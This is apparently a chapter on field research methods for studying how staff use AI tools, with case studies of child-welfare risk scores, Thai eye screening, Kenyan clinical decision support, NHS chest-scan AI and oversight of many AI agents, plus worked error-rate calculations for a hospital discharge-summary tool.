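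After each interview, three to eight members of the team meet for an interpretation session. The researcher retells the interview in order from the notes, while the others ask questions and write down each observation separately. They can ask whether the researcher saw something or only heard about it, a distinction that is easy to forget a week later. Somebody who knows the model should attend, since they may recognise that a worker's odd habit is a response to a known fault. The team later sorts the notes from all its interviews into groups, and those into larger groups, to find what recurs. A small study of one task may need interviews with only four people, while a larger study may need 30 or more. Each interview takes several more hours to interpret.

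### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Researchers used this method to study the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a risk score that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016. When someone phones the county's hotline about a child, a call screener takes the report, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. The screener also runs the tool, which uses county records about the people named in the report to predict how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years, and shows a score from 1 to 20. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. A supervisor makes the final decision. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor who decides otherwise has to explain why. State law requires an investigation of alleged abuse, so the tool mostly affects reports of neglect.

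For over a year, a software fault gave some families the wrong score, often because the tool read parts of their records as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with what workers had seen and done. The fault gave them a rare opportunity, since nobody could ethically show workers wrong scores on purpose. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers opened investigations into almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. The investigators, who visit the family, then offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases they looked into and 15% of the others. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

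These figures show that workers did not simply follow the score, but they don't show why. A worker who noticed that a score was too low and a worker who never looked at it could leave the same record. Workers did pay some attention to the tool, because after it arrived they investigated 71% of the families it rated most at risk, up from 58% of similar families before. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that workers benefited from still seeing the family's full records and hearing the call, and from having learned the job without a score, but the researchers could not test either idea with past data.

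For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) visited a child welfare office twice within two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours with nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the AI tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half. They asked workers to think aloud but stayed quiet themselves during calls. After the first visit, they held an interpretation session and added questions on subjects that kept coming up, such as how workers learned what the tool does.

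Workers often knew something about a family that the score left out or counted wrongly:

- One high score seemed to come mainly from a father's record, but he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so workers overrode it.
- In a case with a low score, the caller had described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting, and workers decided to investigate.
- A long series of reports can raise the score, but sometimes it came from separated parents reporting each other.
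- One parent had a criminal record but had stayed out of trouble for the past decade.

This makes De-Arteaga and colleagues' explanation more believable but doesn't prove it. The visits took place in July 2021, more than three years after the fault had ended, and the county had since changed the model. Much of what the workers knew also came from phone calls, whereas the fault was in how the tool read the records. The fieldwork shows how a worker can have good reason to disagree with a score, but not how workers in 2017 avoided following the wrong ones.

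### Agreement under pressure

The researchers also learned why workers sometimes agreed with a score they thought was wrong. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the default decision to investigate. Nobody knew of an official limit, but some workers felt they had exceeded an unspoken one in certain months. One supervisor said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Staff also had to explain each override in writing. Workers who had used these explanations to criticise a score said the replies mostly explained why the score was right, and some had given up. The county's data would not show whether a supervisor accepted a score because of this pressure or because they trusted the tool.

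One call screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. During the observation, the same screener saw a high score and changed their recommendation from not investigating to investigating, saying "I have to recommend it", although the score was not high enough to trigger the default. A questionnaire, or an interview conducted by an AI system, would probably have recorded only the first answer.

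Workers also held mistaken beliefs about the tool. The county deliberately told them little about how it worked, to keep them from adjusting their entries to get the score they wanted. Workers experimented instead, for example by running the tool without a family member and then again with that person included. They also bet on scores and were often right, but some thought that more people in a report always meant a higher score, when in fact more children slightly lowered it. One screener said that the allegations made no difference, but the score rose when the screener added two.

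The researchers saw only 21 decisions that used the tool, all in one office, so they could not say how often pressure changed the result. It may be rare elsewhere. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports, some with a similar score on the screen. Staff mostly ignored middling scores and explained away those they disagreed with. They changed a decision because of a high score in only two cases. The recordings began soon after the tool was introduced, whereas the Allegheny staff had used theirs for five years and believed they disagreed with it less than they once had.

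### Racial disparities with and without the workers

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) combined the same visits with the county's records. They compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every case the tool scored 15 or higher, with no worker involved in the decision. In their first analysis, the county would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children under this policy, compared with 9 points higher under the workers' actual decisions.

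Shortly before publication, county staff told the researchers that they should have used a different dataset, and sent it to them. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all the analyses with the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
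|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main result held up, but the accuracy comparison did not. The first analysis had found the tool alone 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, and the second found it 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the data could not show which was more accurate. Researchers who work with a deployer's data should ask the deployer to check the analysis well before publication.

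The new data also weaken one reason Cheng and colleagues had for choosing a cut-off of 15, which was that it would lead to about as many investigations as the workers ordered. In the corrected figures, using the tool alone would lead to investigations of about 59% of these children, compared with about 47% for the workers. The original paper had found a smaller gap with the workers at every cut-off from 10 to 20, so the choice of cut-off affects the size of the result but probably not its direction.

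The county objected to the comparison. Erin Dalton, the head of its human services department, called the scenario "so removed from the manner in which this tool has been implemented", as quoted in a TribLive comment piece. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call it "purely theoretical" and compare decisions before and after the county adopted the tool. Across 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, they find that the gap fell by 3.3 points from about 11. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool, so they have an interest in the result, but they are right that the county never let it decide alone.

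Cheng and colleagues asked what would happen if the county took away the workers' discretion, which critics feared it might do to save money, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues asked whether the county was better off with the tool than without it. Both findings could be right, because workers could have narrowed the racial gap that the tool would have produced alone, even if the tool also slightly narrowed the gap in workers' own decisions. Most of the reduction that Rittenhouse and colleagues found was among the highest-scoring families, where the default applies. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the gap in that group shrank from 10.6 to 1.8 points. Before the tool, workers had been investigating high-scoring Black families more often than high-scoring white ones, and the default probably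 brought the two rates closer together.

A developer who tested the tool on old records would have found a gap of about 18 points and might have expected the tool to make the county's decisions much more unequal. In use, the gap stayed about the same or shrank, depending on the dataset. One reason, according to the fieldwork, is that workers discounted old convictions and repeated reports. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a worker says that someone's prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". However, the researchers had shown workers the figures on racial disparities before asking for their thoughts, and people who have just learned that they made a system fairer can easily come up with a flattering explanation. It would have been better to ask them about particular cases first.

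### One person supervising many agents

A call screener in Allegheny County dealt with one score at a time, but people who work with AI agents may have several running at once, each carrying out a long task on its own. An observer who watches only the worker's screen will miss most of the work.

In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of its own staff, who use its Claude models heavily. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company's agents first worked more total hours than its employees in March, and six times as many by August. Agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Managing agents took up 22% of employees' interactive sessions, up from 10%. Even non-technical employees would need about half the work week to read everything their agents wrote.

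Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the reading time for a week's output by team, based on 250 words a minute:

| Team | Hours to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours, and an engineer who spent ten of them reading would get through about 2% of the output. Nobody needs to read all of it, since much of it is probably of no lasting interest. But checking takes longer than reading, and someone in finance who has to trace each number to its source would need far more than 43 hours. People who say "I always check it" can no longer mean that they read everything, so the observer has to find out how they choose what to read.

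That choice may depend on things that have little to do with risk. One engineer in the study said that agents raised trivial and serious problems with the same urgency, as children do with an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger. Some staff have set up an agent to sort the requests from other agents, or to review another agent's work. If the sorting agent puts a dangerous request at the bottom of the list, the person may never see it, even if they read the rest carefully.

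An observer of this kind of work should therefore note:

- which requests the person opens, in what order, and how long the others wait;
- what they look at before they approve something, which might be the work itself, another agent's summary of it, or only the title;
- what they have allowed agents to do without asking;
- what agents finished while the person was in a meeting or asleep, and whether anyone looked at it afterwards;
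- what happens to an approval when the person is in a hurry.

If agents work six hours for every hour an employee works, an average of about 12 hours of agent work takes place during a two-hour interview, more than the observer can watch. The observer can pick ten finished tasks at random from the previous day's logs and ask the employee what they did about each. It is also a finding if the employee does not remember a task at all. Thinking aloud is difficult too, because it takes attention the employee is already short of, so it may be better to record the screen and go through the recording together afterwards.

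Readers should be careful with Anthropic's figures because the company sells these agents, studied itself, and chose what to count from its own logs. Hochstein points out that Anthropic treated idle agents as a problem without asking whether keeping them busy matters to the business. None of the figures above measures how many mistakes got past the staff. Anthropic is also an extreme case, because its employees know the models unusually well, and one described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Staff at an accountancy firm with two agents per person may be able to read everything the agents write. Anthropic's figures are most useful as a warning of what to look for as an employer uses agents more.

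### When people know they are being watched

A person who normally approves an agent's work after a glance may open the file and scroll through it when a researcher is watching. The researcher can use the logs to measure this effect. If someone's median approval time was 50 seconds during the interview but nine seconds over the previous month, they were more careful than usual, and the researcher should say so in the report. The researcher can also visit several times and discard the observations from the first visit, though few people will tolerate being observed for a week.

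The Allegheny workers already believed that management was counting their overrides. If they had thought management invited the researchers, they might have agreed with the tool more often than usual out of caution, and the study would have understated their independence.

An experiment can deal with part of this problem. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment on a risk score in child protection, randomized by family whether workers saw the score. Workers often handled cases with and without the score on the same day, and they knew they were being observed in both. If observation made them more careful in both kinds of case, it would not explain the difference between them. Workers might still have made better decisions overall than on an ordinary day.

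If managers pick the volunteers, the researcher may meet only experienced staff. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child-abuse hotline, less experienced workers made decisions closer to the score than senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. A researcher who met only the veterans would conclude that staff rely on their own judgment, and would miss the people most likely to follow a wrong score. Of the nine call screeners Kawakami and colleagues met, four had done the job without the tool, four had not, and one was unsure. But all four supervisors, who made the final decisions, had at least five years in the post. It is safer to choose people from the staff list, with separate draws for newcomers, veterans and each shift, and to record who declined.

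Interviewing staff, however well they are sampled, leaves out the families. Parents in Allegheny County could not see their scores, according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, and a lawyer who defends them said that many people did not know the tool existed. These parents cannot say how the score affected them, but they can describe the investigation and what the county got wrong about them. A researcher can reach them through family lawyers or parents' groups, without going through the agency that investigated them. Larimer County in Colorado planned to show families their scores if it adopted a similar tool, which would make such interviews more informative.

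The investigators work in other offices and do not see the score either. One Allegheny supervisor said investigators sometimes complained about being sent to families who did not need a visit, and that it was hard to explain why. It would make sense to follow a few cases from the hotline worker to the investigator and ask both about the same family.

The hardest people to find are children whom the county should have visited but did not. Before the tool arrived, call screeners did not learn what happened to a family after making a recommendation, whether or not anyone investigated. Unless that has changed, a screener who confidently explains why a high score was wrong may never have found out whether it was. To find the children who were missed, the researcher has to look in later records, such as new reports or hospital admissions. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite an experiment by Grimon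 and Mills that used later records and found that fewer children went to hospital with injuries when workers could see a score.

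## Examining training, staffing and technical support

Staff may intend to check a system's output but be unable to because the connection is down or forty people are waiting. A researcher who watches one person for two hours on a quiet afternoon can easily miss this. A contextual inquiry therefore also covers support resources, which include staffing, time, equipment, maintenance, training and help.

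### Support as part of the system

Kling called these resources "computing infrastructure". They include physical resources such as space for the equipment, technological ones such as electricity and communication lines, and social ones such as people who know how to use and repair the equipment. Public schools sometimes had trouble using donated advanced computers because they lacked the rest of this infrastructure.

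The Worm Community System, a network service of the 1990s, was meant to help molecular biologists in hundreds of university laboratories work together. Star and Ruhleder, whose study Kling summarises, found it technically well designed. But each laboratory needed a network connection and people who knew the Unix operating system. Both depended on how the laboratory organised its work and what its university provided. This support was uneven and often limited, so the system did little for collaboration.

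Kling gives no figures for how many laboratories used the software. Software that biologists can't run without Unix skills is also arguably not well designed for them. A developer can often either rely on customers to provide more support or build a product that needs less, so a researcher who finds poor support should ask whether the product could need less of it.

At each site, the researcher should find out about:

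- **Training.** How many hours does it take to learn the system and recognise its mistakes, and who pays for them? Junior consultants at Price Waterhouse had to find a client to pay for learning Lotus Notes. The rota shows whether night staff and temporary workers were ever free to attend.
- **Staffing at the busiest hour.** How many people are waiting, and how many staff are on duty? The researcher should time some cases then, because a check that takes two minutes may be easy at three in the afternoon and impossible at nine in the morning.
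- **Connectivity and equipment.** Does the system work on the machines people have, in the rooms where they use them, when everyone else is connected too?
- **Help when the system fails.** Who answers, how soon, and what do staff do in the meantime? It is worth ringing the help desk during a night shift.
- **Maintenance.** Who installs updates, checks that the system still works afterwards, and can switch it off? If the answer is one enthusiast, what happens when that person leaves?

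Help-desk records can make support look better than it is. In HomeNet, a 1990s study of Internet use in ordinary homes, over 70% of households called the help desk, and the callers included some of the more skilled users. Less skilled people gave up, and interviews in their homes revealed many problems nobody had reported. A fall in calls may therefore mean people have stopped using the system.

### Eye screening in Thailand

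Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so Thailand screens people with diabetes for early signs. The country had about 4.5 million diabetes patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, often in batches covering several weeks, and the reply usually took another week or two. Google had developed a deep-learning system that could give a result in under ten minutes and detect the eye disease with more than 90% accuracy, which the company called "human specialist level".

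In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how the system was used in 11 Thai clinics. They watched and interviewed nurses while a separate study measured the system's accuracy. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the fieldwork took eight months and covered clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai.

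Google's system rejected more than a fifth of the eye images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones to keep it accurate. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. A patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not take time off work. Beede and colleagues found that nurses were frustrated when they thought the eye looked healthy and the trip unnecessary. Nurses also lost time retaking or editing images.

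The system sent each image over the Internet for processing, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

This is consistent with the accuracy figure, which covers only the images the system grades. Google and its Thai partners had earlier validated the system on 25,326 gradable images from the national screening programme, so that test excluded the kind of image that later caused problems. If a system rejects 20% of images and grades 95% of the rest correctly, it gives a correct answer for only 76% of all images.

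Rejecting a blurred picture is safer than guessing, since a wrong all-clear could lead to someone losing their sight. The harm came from sending patients on a journey after their pictures were rejected. Specialists had been reading the nurses' pictures remotely for years and could have looked at the rejected ones first. Google could also have shown nurses how to correct a bad picture while the patient was still in the chair, or run the software on a computer in the clinic so that it didn't depend on the internet connection.

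The system in those clinics is now old, and a larger study had encouraging results. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, reports on 7,651 patients screened with Google's system between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. The researchers referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure combines those with signs of disease, those with poor vision and those whose images the system could not grade, so it doesn't show how many made the trip only because of a bad image. A specialist also checked every image, which was a sensible safeguard in a study but saves no specialist time. The study partly overlapped with the fieldwork, so it is not evidence that Google had solved the clinics' problems.

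### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs busy, affordable clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which used a language model to comment on an officer's notes. Officers had to press a button to get the comments, and did so in only about 60% of visits.

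The second version ran automatically whenever an officer finished part of the record, such as the diagnosis. The software sent the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, then showed a green tick, a yellow bell the officer could open or ignore, or a red warning the officer had to acknowledge, but the officer still made every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Penda gave this version to half its clinical officers, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics. The paper gives the total number of visits as 39,849, though its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main part of the study, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which is about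 one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

The benefit was smaller in the first month, when officers had received some training but no coaching.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
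| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

During that first month, Penda's staff shadowed officers at every clinic and found that AI Consult's comments came too late to be useful when many officers used it at once. Testing before launch had missed this fault. Engineers rewrote the software so that answers took under three seconds on average. The team also stopped the software from asking for tests that Penda did not offer.

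The team had first run the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to retract, so the team moved the check earlier. The earlier check did not help officers who wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the drugs, so coaches had to persuade them to write during the visit.

Coaching started in March. Respected colleagues at each clinic showed others how they used the tool, and managers told each officer how often they left a red warning unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, both for officers with the tool and for those without it, whose warnings the software recorded but didn't show. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. By the end, the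 officers who left the most warnings unresolved had started leaving more of them unresolved again, so coaching didn't have a lasting effect on everyone.

Korom and colleagues credit active coaching with much of the improvement. This is plausible, but the software became faster and its warnings improved at around the same time, and the study can't separate these causes. The difference between the two periods is also less certain than it looks in the table. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals shows that, if nothing had really changed, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time for history-taking, 7% for treatment and 18% for diagnosis.

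The raters saw only the notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, and managers were ranking them by how well they met the tool's criteria, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose officers had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

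### A trial of patients' health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a second study, which measured patient outcomes directly. This randomised trial ran at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The researchers counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

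Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it.

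The trial could reliably detect only a very large benefit, a halving of the failure rate. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*) that it would take about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference. The trial began four days after the first study ended, and the researchers randomised officers again, so some in the comparison group had probably just spent 11 weeks with AI Consult. If they had learned from it, the trial would understate the tool's benefit.

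As in the first study, the tool improved officers' notes, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. But when six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 cases with red warnings, they found that officers had ignored the advice in 23% and followed it only partly in 57%. They thought the officer's choice was justified in just 28%. The trial's organisers added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda's managers had pressed officers hard in the first study. More coaching might have helped patients or only produced better notes. Neither study compared the health of patients seen by coached and uncoached officers.

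The reviewers judged 4.2% of the warnings at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Safety assessments of the first version of AI Consult had differed widely depending on who did them. Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a review by many of the researchers who later ran the trial, covers 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Its panel of doctors found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. If that rate applied to Penda's sample, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000. The two teams were probably using different standards, so a researcher who asks who maintains a system should also ask who judges its safety and by what standard.

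The two studies also found different effects on visit length. In the first, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At that difference, an officer who sees five patients an hour would need 17 more minutes to see them, and the queue would grow. In the second, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. A clinic considering buying such a tool should time its own visits on a busy morning before deciding how many officers it needs.

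### Chest scans in English hospitals

Penda already had electronic records, a quality team and a software supplier willing to make changes. Hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) found it harder to introduce AI. In 2023 the NHS gave £21 million to 12 regional networks so that 66 trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals, could use AI on chest X-rays and CT scans. It hoped to shorten waiting times and relieve overworked staff.

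*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, by Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, is a study led by University College London. The team interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. Networks were supposed to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the tools the next month. The three networks the team studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. By June 2025, 43 of the 66 trusts were using the tools with patients.

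Staff gave several reasons for the delays:

- Clinical staff were already overstretched, especially in winter, and had little time to choose or install anything.
- Trusts used different systems to store and display scans, so engineers often had to connect the same AI tool separately at each one.
- Each trust had its own safety and data-protection forms, and many would not accept another trust's. Some approval committees rarely met.
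- Companies that lost the bidding questioned the decisions, and some brought legal challenges.
- Many staff knew little about AI, and some members of the selection panels doubted that they could tell a good bid from a bad one.

The NHS had bought the tools partly because staff were too busy, which was also part of the reason installation was slow. Trusts that hired a project manager installed the tools faster because someone had time to arrange meetings and chase signatures. Elsewhere, hospital staff did this on top of their usual jobs. One network had already given its trusts the same IT systems, so it could connect the tool once for all of them.

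The situation may have been worse than the research found, because two of the 12 networks did not take part. One had joined the programme late, and the other was having so much trouble with installation that it had no time for researchers. As with other volunteer sites, the networks that took part were probably better supported than those that did not.

Suppliers usually trained a few "super users", who then taught their colleagues. Staff learned what the tool did and that they should read each scan themselves before looking at the AI's result. Some senior doctors wanted to know who would be responsible if the AI missed something, but the training did not cover this. At one site, the scan system could not limit the tool to trained staff, so managers decided to keep a list. They recognised that this would be much harder in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff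 change more often.

Most trusts had not switched the tools on when the fieldwork ended in September 2024, so Ramsay and colleagues could not see how doctors used them or whether patients gained. A separate trial suggests that the delay did not necessarily lead to deaths. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* describes LungIMPACT, which tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. The new tools did this kind of sorting in eight of the ten networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied. University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the trial covered 93,326 X-rays in five trusts. The AI sped up one part of the process, but patients were not diagnosed significantly sooner. The trusts had changed nothing else about how they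 cared for these patients, and a faster reading helps little if the patient then waits just as long for the next test.

### Harms, lost benefits and faults in the product

A harm, which leaves someone worse off than they would have been without the system, may be a reason to stop using it until someone fixes it. A lost benefit leaves them where they were, and may only mean that the employer should spend more on support or cancel the contract.

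A developer can fix a problem in the product if a change shipped to every customer would remove it. Developers could have partly fixed many of the problems in Thailand, Kenya and England this way.

| Finding | Harm or lost benefit | What the developer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Thai patients had to travel because the system rejected their pictures | Harm, since specialists had read such pictures remotely | Help nurses take a usable picture. The clinics and the health service decide who has to travel |
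| Slow connections kept patients waiting | Harm | Run the software in the clinic |
| AI Consult's comments came too late | Lost benefit | Make the software faster, as Penda did |
| Officers left good warnings unresolved | Lost benefit | Show fewer poor warnings. Coaching is up to the clinic |
| AI Consult gave unsafe advice | Harm if the officer followed it | Improve the model and its instructions |
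| A third of the NHS trusts were still not using their tools in June 2025 | Lost benefit, if the tools work, plus wasted staff time | Connect to common hospital systems from the start. Contracts and approvals are up to the NHS |

A lost benefit can become a harm once people depend on the system. In the first month of the Penda study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit to a clinic. AI Consult had generated several red warnings recommending oxygen and a recheck of the child's breathing, but warnings did not always appear on the screen then, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. If they did not appear, and the officer would have treated the child the same way without the tool, the fault was a lost benefit. But an officer who has used AI Consult for a year may take the absence of a red warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, and the same fault could then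 kill a child whom the officer would otherwise have saved.

Penda needed people in the clinics to discover that the software slowed down when many officers used it. Now that the cause is known, a developer can test for it from an office by sending the software as many requests at once as 15 busy clinics would.

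## Turning field notes into tests and changes a developer can use

Penda's slow software was easy to pass on to engineers, who can reproduce the problem by sending many requests at once. Most field notes are harder to use. "Doctor signed six summaries in under a minute" describes one moment on one ward, and an engineer can't tell from it what to measure or fix. The researcher first has to work out why the doctor did it and how much damage it could do.

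Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to write a summary for each discharged patient's family doctor. Hospital policy requires a doctor to read and sign each summary before it goes out. Real workplaces have had problems like those in this example.

### Mapping the people and the design

Kling, McKim and King (2003), in *A bit more to it*, examined online forums for scholars, such as servers where researchers post papers before publication. Most discussions treated these forums as ways of processing information. Kling and his co-authors described them instead as socio-technical interaction networks, and Kling wanted a method of analysis that favoured neither the people nor the technology. It asks who interacts, what their incentives are, who is excluded, where resources flow and which design choices matter. At the hospital, a researcher's notes might read:

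1. Hospital doctors sign the summaries, clerks send them and family doctors act on them. The hospital bought the tool from a software company, which built it on another company's general-purpose model.
2. Managers want beds free by noon, and no patient can leave until a doctor has signed.
3. Patients never see their summaries, although many would notice if one listed a drug they had stopped taking. Family doctors have no way to send back a correction.
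4. The hospital's doctors save typing time. Family doctors spend unpaid time sorting out mistakes, and the hospital never hears about it.
5. The tool has a button that signs a whole batch of summaries at once, and its text has no links to the parts of the record it came from.

The map suggests a connection between the batch button and the noon target that a list of the software's features would not have shown. It also shows that the family doctors are the people to interview next. Only they know how many mistakes reach them, and a researcher who stayed inside the hospital would never meet these doctors.

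### Writing the mechanism and looking for exceptions

The researcher's first explanation of how the events are linked might be that the tool lists a drug the hospital has stopped, a doctor hurrying to free a bed signs without reading, and the family doctor then renews the prescription. The researcher next searches the notes for cases that contradict this explanation.

Suppose the researcher watched 30 signing sessions, 20 in the morning and ten in the afternoon. Doctors signed without reading in 15 of the morning sessions (75%) and six of the afternoon ones (60%). If the noon target were the main cause, the gap should probably be wider. The most useful sessions to compare are the five mornings when a doctor read everything and the six afternoons when a doctor read nothing. Suppose the doctors on all five mornings were signing for patients they had treated themselves, while on five of the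 six afternoons they were signing for patients of a colleague who had gone home. Doctors may sign without reading mainly when they don't know the patient and so couldn't spot most mistakes without opening the full record.

Dropping the noon target would leave the hospital with fewer free beds and might change little. Sending each summary to the doctor who treated the patient, before that doctor's shift ends, might help more.

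The new explanation fits these 30 sessions partly because the researcher built it from them. To test it, the researcher should write down what doctors will do in the next ten sessions and then go back and watch. An explanation with no exceptions may be too vague to be proved wrong.

### How many errors get through

The tool writes 1,000 summaries a week, of which 20 (2%) contain a serious error. The hospital based its policy on the assumption that doctors catch 90% of these, so two would go out uncorrected each week. The researcher finds that doctors read only 40% of the summaries and catch 80% of the errors in those they read. They therefore catch 32% of all errors (0.4 × 0.8), or about six a week, and about 14 go out uncorrected instead of two. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, so testing the model alone would not reveal the difference.

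The number of serious errors that go out is N × e × (1 − r × c), where N is the number of summaries, e is the share with a serious error, r is the share that doctors read, and c is the share of errors that readers catch. The researcher can use this formula to compare remedies.

| Situation | Serious errors sent out each week |
|---|---|
| The policy's assumption | 2 |
| What happens now | 13.6 |
| The developer halves the error rate | 6.8 |
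| Doctors read 80% of summaries | 7.2 |
| Doctors read every summary | 4 |
| The developer halves the error rate and doctors read 80% | 3.6 |

More reading alone cannot get the number down to two, because readers miss one error in five. The developer alone could get it to two only by cutting the error rate from 2% to about 0.3%. Halving the error rate and doubling the reading reduce the number by about the same amount, so the hospital and the developer can reasonably choose between them on cost.

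The calculation assumes that errors are equally common in the summaries doctors read and the ones they don't. If doctors mostly read about complicated patients, and those summaries contain 60% of the errors, only about ten errors go out. If doctors skip long summaries, and the ones they read contain 20% of the errors, about 17 go out.

Small samples add more uncertainty. If the 40% comes from watching what happened to 50 summaries, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%, which would put the weekly number between 11 and 16. The tool's logs can narrow this range if they record whether a doctor opened each summary, though a doctor can open one without reading it. The 80% is harder to measure because an observer cannot count mistakes that nobody noticed. A developer could estimate it by giving doctors old summaries with known errors, away from live patients, and counting the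 errors they find.

This exercise would also show which errors readers catch. A doctor can spot an absurd dose from the summary alone, but not a drug that the summary leaves out. The 2% figure may therefore combine errors that staff usually catch with errors they usually miss. A developer can then count omissions separately in its pre-deployment evaluation and set a stricter limit for them.

### Context specification

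*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a repeatable way to prepare such findings for evaluators. Context specification turns people's loosely worded concerns about a system into "constructs", which are defined ideas that someone can measure through visible signs. One such construct is over-reliance, which an observer can measure by counting how often staff accept a wrong answer.

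The team starts with existing documents and logs, any rules that apply, and information about the people involved (including those the system affects), the system's purpose and likely uses, and the workplace's constraints and habits. It collects concerns through interviews, workshops, surveys and documents, then groups and filters them and defines each one that remains. Finally, it traces how the system's behaviour could lead to the outcome people care about, and picks signs to look for along the way. A language model can help by summarising policies and suggesting topics, but Holmes and colleagues think that learning about incentives, workarounds and time pressure usually requires talking to people.

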